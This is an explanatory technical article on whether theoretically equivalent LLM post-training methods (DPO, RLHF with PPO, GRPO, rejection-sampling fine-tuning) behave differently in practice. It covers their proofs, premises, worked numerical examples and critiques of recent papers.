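# When theoretically equivalent alignment training methods behave differently in practice

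## The training methods and what "equivalent" can mean

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions, give responses that people prefer and answer checkable questions correctly. This later stage is called post-training. Some post-training methods use human comparisons between responses, and others use an automatic check on the answer. Theorists have proved that several of these methods are equivalent, but on real models with limited data, the equivalent methods often produce different models.

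The choice matters in practice because the methods need very different amounts of computing resources. The least demanding need one ordinary training run on a stored dataset, while reinforcement learning needs several large networks in memory at once and fresh text from the model at every step. If the simpler methods were interchangeable with reinforcement learning, there would be little reason to use it.

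In practice, developers tend to use both. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how the research institute Ai2 trained its open model Tülu 3. Ai2 used supervised training on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs of responses, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts. The developers of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 alternated between methods. They ran reinforcement learning, used the resulting model to build a filtered dataset of roughly 800,000 samples, did supervised training on that dataset, and then ran reinforcement learning again.

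### Policies, preferences and rewards

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response, π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called a policy. The setting is simpler than most of reinforcement learning because prompts come from a dataset, the whole response usually counts as a single action, and the response gets one score at the end.

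Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given target responses by minimizing the loss −log π(y | x) for each prompt x and target y. The targets may come from human writers or from another model. The resulting model usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, that later training should stay close to.

Good target responses are expensive to write. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better. A preference pair records one such judgement: a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. To turn these judgements into something a training method can optimise, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

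P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these chances, so the absolute level of a reward can't be inferred from comparisons.

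An explicit reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically take a language model, add a small output layer that gives the whole response one score, and train it so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. The loss for a pair is −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one).

Maximising that score without restraint tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on. The usual restraint is a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

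KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses y drawn from π

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the reference policy splits its probability 50/50 between two responses and the trained policy splits it 90/10. The divergence is 0.37 starting from the trained policy and 0.51 starting from the reference policy. RLHF uses the version that starts from the trained policy, which grows large when the trained policy often produces responses that the reference policy would almost never give.

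Put together, these pieces give the objective that most of the theory is about:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. In the two-response example, the shift from 50/50 to 90/10 adds 0.4 times the reward gap to the expected reward and incurs a penalty of 0.37β. The shift is a net gain only if the better response's reward exceeds the other's by more than about 0.92β, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference. However, Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common as training has moved towards tasks with checkable answers, and that many such training runs don't use them at all.

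### What one training step does

Some writers use RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) to mean any method that learns from human preferences. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use the term only for the two-stage method, a narrower usage that allows RLHF to be compared with DPO. The first stage fits a reward model to preference pairs. The second optimises the policy against that reward model, traditionally with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

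In a PPO step, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The algorithm compares that prediction with what actually followed to calculate the token's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. PPO also limits how far a single batch can move the policy. Once a token's probability has shifted in the intended direction by more than a set fraction, the token stops contributing to the update. According to Lambert, PPO commonly makes one to four updates per batch before the policy generates new responses.

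*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, 64 in the paper's experiments. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets that same advantage. For example, if correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and one response out of four is correct, the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of a policy update but puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward.

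Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, has no separate reward model and generates no text during training. It works with an implicit reward, β × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which is high for a response that training has made more probable than it was under the reference policy. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this quantity in place of the score:

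loss = −log σ(implicit reward of the preferred response − implicit reward of the rejected one)

A training step takes a batch of stored pairs, computes the probability of both responses under the trained policy and the reference policy, and raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. The update is stronger for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. The substitution follows from the form of the best policy under the KL-penalised objective.

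Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is the simplest of these methods. The model generates several responses to each prompt, a checker discards those that fail, and the model is trained on the rest with ordinary SFT. The checker can be a program that compares final answers, or a reward model that keeps only the top-scoring responses. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, and calls the method one of the most widely used and least documented in the field. Wrong answers have no effect on the model in RFT, whereas GRPO lowers their probability.

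### Where the training responses come from

Offline training uses responses collected beforehand, while online training keeps sampling new responses from the model as it trains. DPO and RFT are offline in their standard forms, and PPO and GRPO are online.

That division is customary but not necessary. In online DPO, the policy generates new pairs during training, a person or an automated system labels them, and the DPO loss applies as before. Shao and colleagues also tested an online version of RFT, which samples from the current policy instead of the SFT model. A comparison between standard DPO and PPO therefore changes at least the loss and the source of the data, and the result alone cannot show which mattered.

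The term "on-policy" is used in two senses. In reinforcement learning, it describes data sampled from the exact current version of the policy. Lambert observes that people who work on preference training often also use it for responses sampled from the model before preference training began. Tülu 3's "on-policy" preference data fit only this looser sense once training is under way, because the policy has changed since the data were sampled. Claims about gradients depend on the strict sense. Even PPO and GRPO meet it only approximately, since they often make several updates on a batch before sampling again.

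### Four claims behind one word

Two methods share an optimum if both would end at the same best policy, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy. The well-known result about DPO and RLHF establishes that they are equivalent in this sense. It doesn't cover how either method reaches that policy or how much data it needs.

Two methods share a gradient if they push the model's parameters in the same direction on average, at any setting of those parameters. Lambert gives the example of Dr. GRPO and RLOO. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, and RLOO is an older algorithm that compares each response with the average of the *other* responses to the same prompt. If one response out of four is correct, Dr. GRPO gives it an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25, while RLOO gives 1 and −0.33. With four responses, every RLOO advantage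 is 4/3 times the Dr. GRPO one, whatever the rewards, so changing the learning rate can compensate for the difference.

Shao and colleagues wrote SFT, RFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO as versions of a single expression: take responses from some data source, and adjust the log-probability of each token by some coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is always 1. For RFT it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and for GRPO it can be negative. The expression is useful for sorting the methods because it shows that they can differ in their data, their coefficients, or both, but it does not prove that any two of them have the same gradient.

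A stricter kind of equivalence requires the two methods to pass through the same sequence of models during training, which neither a common optimum nor a common average gradient guarantees. Shi and colleagues note that RLHF and DPO differ in their training trajectories and convergence rates even where their solutions coincide. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, that DPO moves toward a single solution fixed in advance by the dataset and β, while online reinforcement learning takes steps based on freshly sampled batches. Reinforcement learning algorithms routinely subtract a baseline from the reward. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes individual steps less noisy, so two runs can have the same average gradient and still follow different paths. The path matters mainly because developers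 usually stop training well before the model stops changing. For instance, they commonly train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

A developer with a fixed budget wants to know whether two methods give the same result from the same finite dataset. Methods that share an optimum can still give different results, as a very small example shows.

In a simple example, a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. Labellers compare A with B ten times and prefer A seven times. By chance, no comparison includes C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between A and B that best fits these data is log(7/3), or about 0.85.

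Any policy that makes A 7/3 times as probable as B minimizes the DPO loss. For example, the probabilities of A, B and C could be 35%, 15% and 50%, or 7%, 3% and 90%. The policy that training reaches depends on how the updates that adjust A and B also change the probability of C.

RLHF has no comparisons involving C either, but its reward model still scores C based on whatever C has in common with A and B. In the second stage, the policy generates C, and training adjusts C's probability according to that score. If C happens to score the same as A, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 41%, 18% and 41%, which DPO need not match.

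With unlimited comparisons drawn from the reference policy, C would appear many times and both methods would reach the same policy. So they share an optimum, but they can still produce different policies from these ten comparisons.

The example depends on how the models generalise. If each response had its own free parameter, and both methods started from the reference policy with equal scores, simple gradient descent would take them both to 48%, 21% and 31%. Real networks reuse their parameters across responses, and a network that scores text need not generalise to C in the same way as a network that writes it.

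RLHF and DPO can also disagree when no response is missing from the data. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the true reward depends on only a few of many features. The reward model and the policy can both represent the right answer exactly, yet RLHF can recover a good reward from far fewer comparisons than DPO needs.

### The equivalences and their premises

Four equivalences are relevant to choosing between these methods. When two methods that have been proved equivalent give different results, either a premise of the proof has failed or the proof concerns a different kind of equivalence. Two of the premises concern realizability and coverage. A target is realizable if some setting of the model's parameters expresses it exactly. Coverage is the extent to which the training data include the responses that a trained policy might produce.

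| Equivalence | Sense of the proof | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and two-stage RLHF | Same optimum | Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model; the true reward and its best policy are both realizable; data are unlimited and cover every response; both methods use the same β and reference policy; optimisation is exact |
| Implicit and explicit rewards | Same optimum: both forms can express every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, so they have the same best fit to unlimited preferences | The policy can represent any distribution over responses; the explicit reward model can represent any reward; the reference policy gives every response some probability; β is above zero |
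| SFT on filtered samples and reinforcement learning | Same average gradient, up to a constant factor | Samples come from the current policy; the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail; every passing sample stays in the data; there is no KL penalty |
| Offline and online optimisation of the same preference loss | Same optimum | Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model; the best policy is realizable; the offline data cover every response that the online policy could produce; data are unlimited; optimisation is exact |

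## The proof that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

RLHF scores text that the policy has just generated, while DPO trains the policy to distinguish between the two responses in a stored pair. Rafailov and colleagues connected the two methods by deriving a formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective and then solving it for the reward.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Take one prompt x and any reward function r. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL divergence is itself an average over responses drawn from π, so both parts fit under one average. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising

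average of [ log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y) / β ]

The next step absorbs the reward into the reference policy, by defining a new distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so we only need to minimise the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The unique optimal policy is therefore π*.

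The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Developers can't compute this policy directly, because the normalizing constant Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 possible responses of just 50 tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues got around this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

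r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model only reward differences affect people's choices, so the second term cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

This gives the probability of a human choice in terms of the best policy, with no reward function and no Z(x). The policy can then be fitted by maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Replacing the unknown π* with a trainable policy and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice gives the DPO loss.

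We can check that π* minimizes this loss. Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, and let m be the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. Over many labels, the average loss is −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m). Its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − p, so the minimum is where σ(m) = p. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), so at the minimum m equals the true reward difference. This step does not depend on the probabilities the reference policy assigns to the two responses.

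Matching every reward difference fixes the implicit reward only up to a constant for each prompt, but this is enough to determine the policy. If two policies had implicit rewards that differed by a constant c for that prompt, one would give every response exp(c/β) times the probability the other does. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so c must be zero.

### The premises

The Bradley-Terry model links rewards to choices. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) consider this model unreasonable for data pooled across many raters, which is how developers collect preferences at scale. Raters with different tastes can, as a group, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards reproduces that cycle. If the model is false but the other premises hold, DPO and RLHF still agree on the best policy because both fit the same Bradley-Terry likelihood,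 but that policy is best for the wrong reward.

The derivation also lets π be any distribution over responses, but a real network has a fixed number of parameters and can't express them all. Shi and colleagues analyse both methods over restricted classes of policies and rewards, where the argument above no longer holds. The reference policy must also give every response some probability, since no finite reward can raise a probability of zero.

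The data premise requires comparisons that connect all the responses to a prompt, at least through a chain of intermediate ones, and enough labels on each pair to show how often people choose each response. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of preference datasets use a single rater or give only the raters' combined verdict. With one label on a pair, the observed p is 1, and the DPO loss keeps falling as m grows without limit. An unrestricted reward model has the same problem, because its loss has the same form.

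Finally, both methods must use the same β and reference policy, and each must reach its minimum exactly. Rafailov and colleagues' experiments suggest that PPO didn't reach its minimum. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was trained directly on the classifier's scores and DPO only on preference pairs. Exact optimisation of the true objective would earn at least as much reward as any other policy from the same network at the same KL divergence, so the shortfall must come from PPO's optimisation.

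### RLHF as a longer route to maximum likelihood

Swamy and colleagues proved a version of the equivalence that holds even with limited data and a restricted policy, as long as the reward model and the policy match in a particular way.

They describe training as projection, which means picking the distribution in a set that is closest to some target. This can be done in two ways because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Forward KL projection minimises KL(target ‖ model), which is large when the model gives little probability to something common in the target. When the target is a dataset, this is the same as maximum likelihood. Reverse KL projection minimises KL(model ‖ target), which has the same argument order as the RLHF penalty.

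Reward-model training is a forward projection of the preference data onto the set of reward models. The reinforcement learning stage is a reverse projection onto the set of policies, because the RLHF objective reduces to KL(π ‖ π*), as derived above. DPO is a single forward projection of the data onto the set of policies.

The simplest of their theorems leaves out the reference policy and sets β to 1. In place of the KL penalty, the objective has a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. Every policy π then defines a reward function, log π(y | x). Suppose the reward model can represent exactly these functions and no others. The proof takes three steps:

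1. Reward-model training and direct policy training search the same set of functions for the best fit to the same data. If the best-fitting policy is π̂, the best-fitting reward is log π̂.
2. The ideal policy for that reward has probabilities proportional to exp(log π̂), which is π̂ again.
3. The policy class contains π̂, so the reverse projection returns it unchanged.

RLHF therefore has the same optima as maximum likelihood alone. This holds even if there are few comparisons and they cover the possible responses poorly. When several functions fit the data equally well, the two methods share a set of optima, but two training runs may reach different ones. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, every policy with the right ratio of A to B is optimal for both methods, so the methods can settle on different policies.

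Adding the reference policy back requires a stronger assumption. DPO's implicit reward subtracts log π_ref, so a restricted policy class may now express a different set of reward functions from those available to the reward model. Swamy and colleagues therefore assume realizability, meaning that, of all possible policies, the one that fits the data best with the reference term and the one that fits best without it both belong to the policy class. Under this assumption, and with β still at 1, they prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy.

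Developers often start the reward model from the same checkpoint as the policy, which makes the matching assumption plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Swamy and colleagues also consider reward training that is limited to a simpler subset of rewards. Under further realizability assumptions, RLHF then amounts to maximum likelihood over only the policies that are optimal for those rewards. They use this result to explain why online training performed better in their experiments.

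A related theorem concerns SPIN, which treats human-written responses as preferred and the model's own samples as rejected. In a version with a linear loss, the average update equals the SFT update plus the average gradient of log π(y | x) over the model's samples. That second term is zero because it is the gradient of the policy's total probability, which is always 1. This version of SPIN therefore has the same average gradient as SFT for any policy class, and the samples add only noise.

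There is also a more general reason to expect no benefit from RLHF's separate reward model. The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that no computation on a dataset can add information about the source of the data. RLHF computes the reward model from human comparisons, then uses it to label newly generated responses. Because people make no new judgments at either step, these labels contain no information about human preferences that was not already in the comparisons, and the reward model may have lost some of the information in them.

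This argument limits how much information is available but not how easily a network can use it. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku puzzle, which gets easier as squares are filled in even though the starting clues already determine the answer. The argument also requires both methods to learn from the same data. A reward model trained on additional comparisons gives RLHF information that DPO lacks.

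### An optimum that favours the worse response

The optimal policy that the two methods share may not rank responses as people do. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a good one with a reward of 1 and a poor one with a reward of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the good one 73% of the time. The reference policy produces the good response 9.1% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 10. Let β be 0.5.

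The formula for the best policy multiplies the reference odds by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39. The new odds are 0.739 to 1, so the good response has a probability of only 42.5%.

The table compares this policy with three others. The DPO column assumes the labels occur in their true proportions, 73% favouring the good response and 27% the poor one.

| Probability of the good response | Average reward | β × KL | RLHF objective (higher is better) | Average DPO loss (lower is better) |
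|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% (reference policy) | 0.091 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.693 |
| 42.5% | 0.425 | 0.196 | 0.229 | 0.582 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.223 | 0.584 |
| 73.1% | 0.731 | 0.598 | 0.133 | 0.620 |

Both methods reach their optimum when the good response has a probability of 42.5%. That is more than four times its probability before training, but raising it to 50% would increase the KL penalty by more than the reward. Lowering β to 0.4 fixes the ranking, because the optimum under both methods then gives the good response a probability of 54.9%.

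Chen and colleagues had already derived this shared formula in 2024. In their version, the optimal policy's odds of producing the first response rather than the second equal the reference model's odds times (α / (1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of people who prefer the first response. They also pointed out that the ideal result of either method can rank some pairs wrongly.

They also estimated how often this should happen. Using a dataset with several raters per pair, they calculated the share of pairs that four open models would rank correctly if trained perfectly. With a mid-range β, the share was 93% to 99%. The actual models ranked only 40% to 42% correctly, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for response length. By these estimates, the KL penalty accounts for very little of the misranking in finished models.

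### The claim that the equivalence is conditional

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a much stronger conclusion from cases like this one. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum favours the human-preferred response in every pair. In symbols, for a reward difference Δr between the preferred and rejected responses, the condition is

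log [π_ref(preferred) / π_ref(rejected)] > −Δr / β

The two-response example fails this test, since log(1/10) is −2.30 and −Δr/β is −2. The table shows that DPO and RLHF still have the same optimum there, although Yang and colleagues' claim implies that they should differ. This holds in general. The average DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward difference equals Δr, so the policy's log-odds equal the reference log-odds plus Δr/β. The RLHF optimum has the same log-odds, whether or not that sum is positive.

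Yang and colleagues' proof goes wrong because it counts only the labels that favour the preferred response. They start from the RLHF optimum and slightly raise the odds of that response. The loss on those labels falls, so they conclude that the RLHF optimum can't minimise the DPO loss and that DPO's true optimum lies at infinite odds. In the example, moving from 42.5% to 50% lowers the loss on those labels from 0.313 to 0.275, but it raises the loss on the opposite labels from 1.313 to 1.426, and the weighted average goes up.

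The same step would also imply that DPO and RLHF are never equivalent. The fall in loss doesn't depend on the reference odds, so the argument would work just as well for pairs that satisfy the paper's condition. The half of the proof that is supposed to establish equivalence uses the full Bradley-Terry probabilities, under which labels in both directions count.

Real datasets usually have just one label per pair, but this doesn't support the argument, because neither DPO nor an unrestricted reward model trained on that label has a finite optimum. As the model's reward gap grows, the best policy for it gives the rejected response less and less probability. DPO and RLHF differ in this setting only if RLHF gets the true reward while DPO gets a single label, and that is a difference in data. Yang and colleagues have found the condition under which the shared optimum ranks pairs as people do,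 but the equivalence doesn't depend on that condition.

They concede much of this in their appendices. In one, they say that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the optimum favours. In Appendix F, they accept that RLHF also ends up preferring the rejected response when the condition fails. They reply that RLHF reaches this result openly, as the best trade-off for its stated objective, and that a developer can diagnose the problem and adjust β or improve the reward model. With DPO, they argue, the loss curve would not reveal the problem.

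This distinction seems minor. Changing β moves the DPO and RLHF optima by exactly the same amount. RLHF's training curves would look healthy too. In the example, average reward rises from 0.09 to 0.42 while the ranking stays wrong. DPO already computes the probabilities of both responses at every step, so a developer can check the ranking with almost no extra computation.

Their point about slow training is better. The weight on a DPO update shrinks as the policy improves on the reference, even if the policy still favours the rejected response. If β is 0.1 and the reference log-odds are −47, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally probable. Chen and colleagues similarly found that DPO rarely reverses a ranking that the reference policy gets wrong. This can keep DPO from reaching the optimum in a limited amount of training, but it doesn't change the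 optimum.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, at β = 0.1. This is far more than Chen and colleagues' estimates would suggest. The models and datasets differ, but the scale of the rewards is probably part of the reason. Yang and colleagues' average Δr/β is 0.20, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time at that difference. Either the labels are nearly random, or these rewards aren't on the Bradley-Terry scale.

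Larger rewards might not lower the figure by much, because the reference log-odds have a standard deviation of about 47. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a shorter response often has a far higher probability regardless of quality. Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are usually longer, so many of these violations may reflect length more than a tendency of the model to assign bad answers higher probability.

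### The constrained alternative

Yang and colleagues' remedy is constrained preference optimization (CPO). It adds a third term to the RLHF objective, γ times the average log-odds of preferred over rejected responses, which directly rewards the policy for ranking pairs correctly. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with a margin subtracted inside σ:

margin = γ × [1 / π_ref(preferred) + 1 / π_ref(rejected)]

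The margin is largest for responses that have low probability under the reference policy. In the two-response example, the bracket is 12.1, and a γ of 0.02 moves the optimum from 42.5% to 54.5%. The policy at 54.5% scores 0.214 on the original RLHF objective, below the 0.229 at 42.5%. CPO ranks the responses correctly by optimizing a different objective, so it doesn't restore the equivalence between DPO and ordinary RLHF.

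Even the link to the constrained objective is approximate. The exact margin depends on probabilities under the optimal policy, which are unknown, so CPO uses the reference policy's probabilities instead. Yang and colleagues bound the resulting error only when γ is below about 0.18β times the smallest probability that the reference policy gives any response in the data. With β at 0.1, the limit is under 0.02 times that probability, which is tiny for responses of realistic length. Their main experiments use a γ of 0.25. They reply that CPO's guarantee of correct rankings doesn't depend on the approximation being accurate.

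CPO performed better than DPO in the paper's tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses, CPO's win rate after correcting for length was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, CPO's win rate was 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO.

The gap widened when they deliberately made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO's length-corrected win rates were then 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is decent evidence that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor. None of the comparisons includes a model trained with two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether RLHF would have done better than DPO from the same starting point.

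## When the model cannot express the best policy

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum requires a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. Theorists call such a policy tabular because it is effectively a table with a separate adjustable entry for every response to every prompt. *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (Gopalan, 2025) points out that real language models aren't tabular, because all of their output probabilities depend on the same few billion parameters.

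A network's policy class is the set of policies it can express by varying its parameters. Similarly, a reward model's reward class is the set of reward functions it can express. If the best policy for the RLHF objective lies outside the policy class, neither DPO nor RLHF can produce it, and the two methods may produce different policies even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Unlike the ranking condition that Yang and colleagues proposed, this limitation does break the equivalence.

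In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) derived error bounds for RLHF and DPO over restricted classes, with linear rewards and log-linear policies, both built from weighted sums of fixed features. More recent work describes which policy DPO picks when the model cannot express the best one, and the conditions under which RLHF would pick a better policy.

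### What DPO fits when the true reward is out of reach

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse DPO with unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Each policy in the class has an implicit reward, and DPO can choose only among these. If one of them matches the true reward, DPO finds it. If none does, DPO finds the closest one, measured by

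distance = sum over pairs of [number of comparisons × KL(true choice probabilities ‖ modelled choice probabilities)]

The true choice probabilities are the chances that people prefer each response in the pair, and the modelled ones are the chances computed from the implicit reward. (Gopalan and colleagues call this a reverse-KL projection, but its arguments are in the order of the forward projection described earlier.) A tabular policy can match every pair, so how often each pair is compared does not affect its optimum. A restricted policy may be unable to match them all, and errors on frequently compared pairs add more to the loss. Two datasets labelled by the same people can therefore lead DPO to different policies just because they contain different pairs.

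Gopalan and colleagues show how severe this problem can be, using an example with one prompt and three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response starts with probability one third and the expected reward is 2.

When β is 2, a tabular policy would end at probabilities of 31%, 51% and 19% for responses 1, 2 and 3, but no value of θ gives these probabilities. Making response 2 more likely than response 3 requires a negative θ, which makes response 1 less likely than response 3 even though response 1 has a higher reward.

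The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a shared constant. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Their true reward gap is 1 and their implicit reward gap is βθ, so DPO sets βθ = 1, which gives θ = 0.5. The probabilities become 51%, 19% and 31%. The best response has lost almost half its probability, and the expected reward has fallen to about 1.88, which is lower than before training.

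RLHF with an accurate reward model moves θ in the opposite direction. Raising θ from zero shifts probability from response 2 to response 1, which lowers the expected reward, so RLHF lowers θ. Gopalan and colleagues approximate the objective near the reference policy, which is accurate when β is large, and get θ = −1/(2β), or −0.25 at β = 2. Solving the objective exactly gives θ = −0.33, probabilities of 23%, 45% and 32%, and an expected reward of 2.13. The comparison counts don't affect this result, because with unlimited data the reward model learns all three rewards.

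Neither scarce data nor poor optimisation can explain DPO's failure in this example. Gopalan and colleagues also point out that the reference policy gives every response a one-third chance, so covering every response does not prevent the failure. But much of the failure comes from the skewed comparison data. If labellers compared pairs sampled from the uniform reference policy, each pair would be equally common. DPO would then reach θ = −0.21 and an expected reward of 2.08, which is worse than RLHF but better than no training. The restricted policy explains why DPO does worse than RLHF, but DPO falls below its starting point only when the dataset is also skewed.

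### Which method does better depends on which model is weak

RLHF trains a reward model and a policy, either of which might lack capacity, while DPO trains only a policy. Shi and colleagues compared the methods for every combination of adequate and weak reward and policy classes, still with unlimited data and exact optimisation. A reward class is adequate if it contains the true reward, and a policy class if it contains the best policy. Shi and colleagues judged each method by the RLHF objective, evaluated with the true reward.

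When both classes are adequate, the methods tie, since each reaches the best policy.

When only the policy class is weak, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, because its reward model recovers the true reward and its second stage then finds the best policy in the class from which DPO also chooses. The same reasoning applies to online DPO, so drawing fresh responses doesn't generally close the gap. Shi and colleagues give three-response examples in which DPO does strictly worse, but these are constructed cases and don't indicate how large the gap usually is. In one of them, DPO doesn't change the initial policy at all. Gopalan and colleagues object that this example relies on a degenerate, symmetric reward, unlike their own example.

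When the policy class contains the best policy but the reward class does not contain the true reward, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. DPO can reach the best policy, while RLHF optimises an incorrect reward.

When the reward class and the policy class are both weak, either RLHF or DPO can perform better. If the reward class contains exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class, the two methods reach the same policy, as Swamy and colleagues prove for matching classes. Online DPO can outperform both.

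Gopalan and colleagues' three responses illustrate all of this. The weak policy is the one with the single parameter θ, and the weak reward model has a single parameter s, so it can only give scores of s, −s and 0. The adequate models have no restrictions. As before, β is 2 and nearly all comparisons in the dataset are between responses 1 and 3. The expected reward is 2.00 before training, and the table gives its value afterward.

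| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Adequate | Weak | 2.13 | 1.88 | 2.10 |
| Weak | Adequate | 1.88 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Weak | Weak | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.10 |

RLHF fails when the reward model is weak and the policy is adequate. The reward model learns s = 1 from comparisons between responses 1 and 3, which gives the best response the lowest score. The second stage then lowers that response's probability.

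With a weak policy and an adequate reward model, online DPO stops at θ = −0.28, close to the RLHF solution but short of it. Their scores, including the KL penalty, are nearly equal, at 2.054 for online DPO and 2.055 for RLHF. The results differ because the methods correct different errors. For a pair of responses sampled from the current policy, the average RLHF gradient depends on the difference between the implicit and true reward gaps, while the online DPO gradient depends on the difference between the predicted and true choice probabilities. The logistic function flattens at large gaps, so online DPO gives relatively little weight to a large error between two gaps that both predict a near-certain choice. When all the gaps are small, the function is nearly a straight line and the two gradients agree up to a constant factor. Online DPO should therefore fall well short of RLHF only where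 some responses are much better than others and the policy can't express those differences.

In the bottom row, online DPO wins because it uses pairs from the current policy, which include the comparisons with response 2 that the stored dataset almost entirely lacks. The benefit comes more from these new labels than from the DPO loss. RLHF would also settle at θ = −0.28 if the developer kept refitting the weak reward model on newly labelled pairs from the current policy. The row therefore supports collecting fresh preferences, but it gives little reason to prefer DPO to RLHF when both have access to them.

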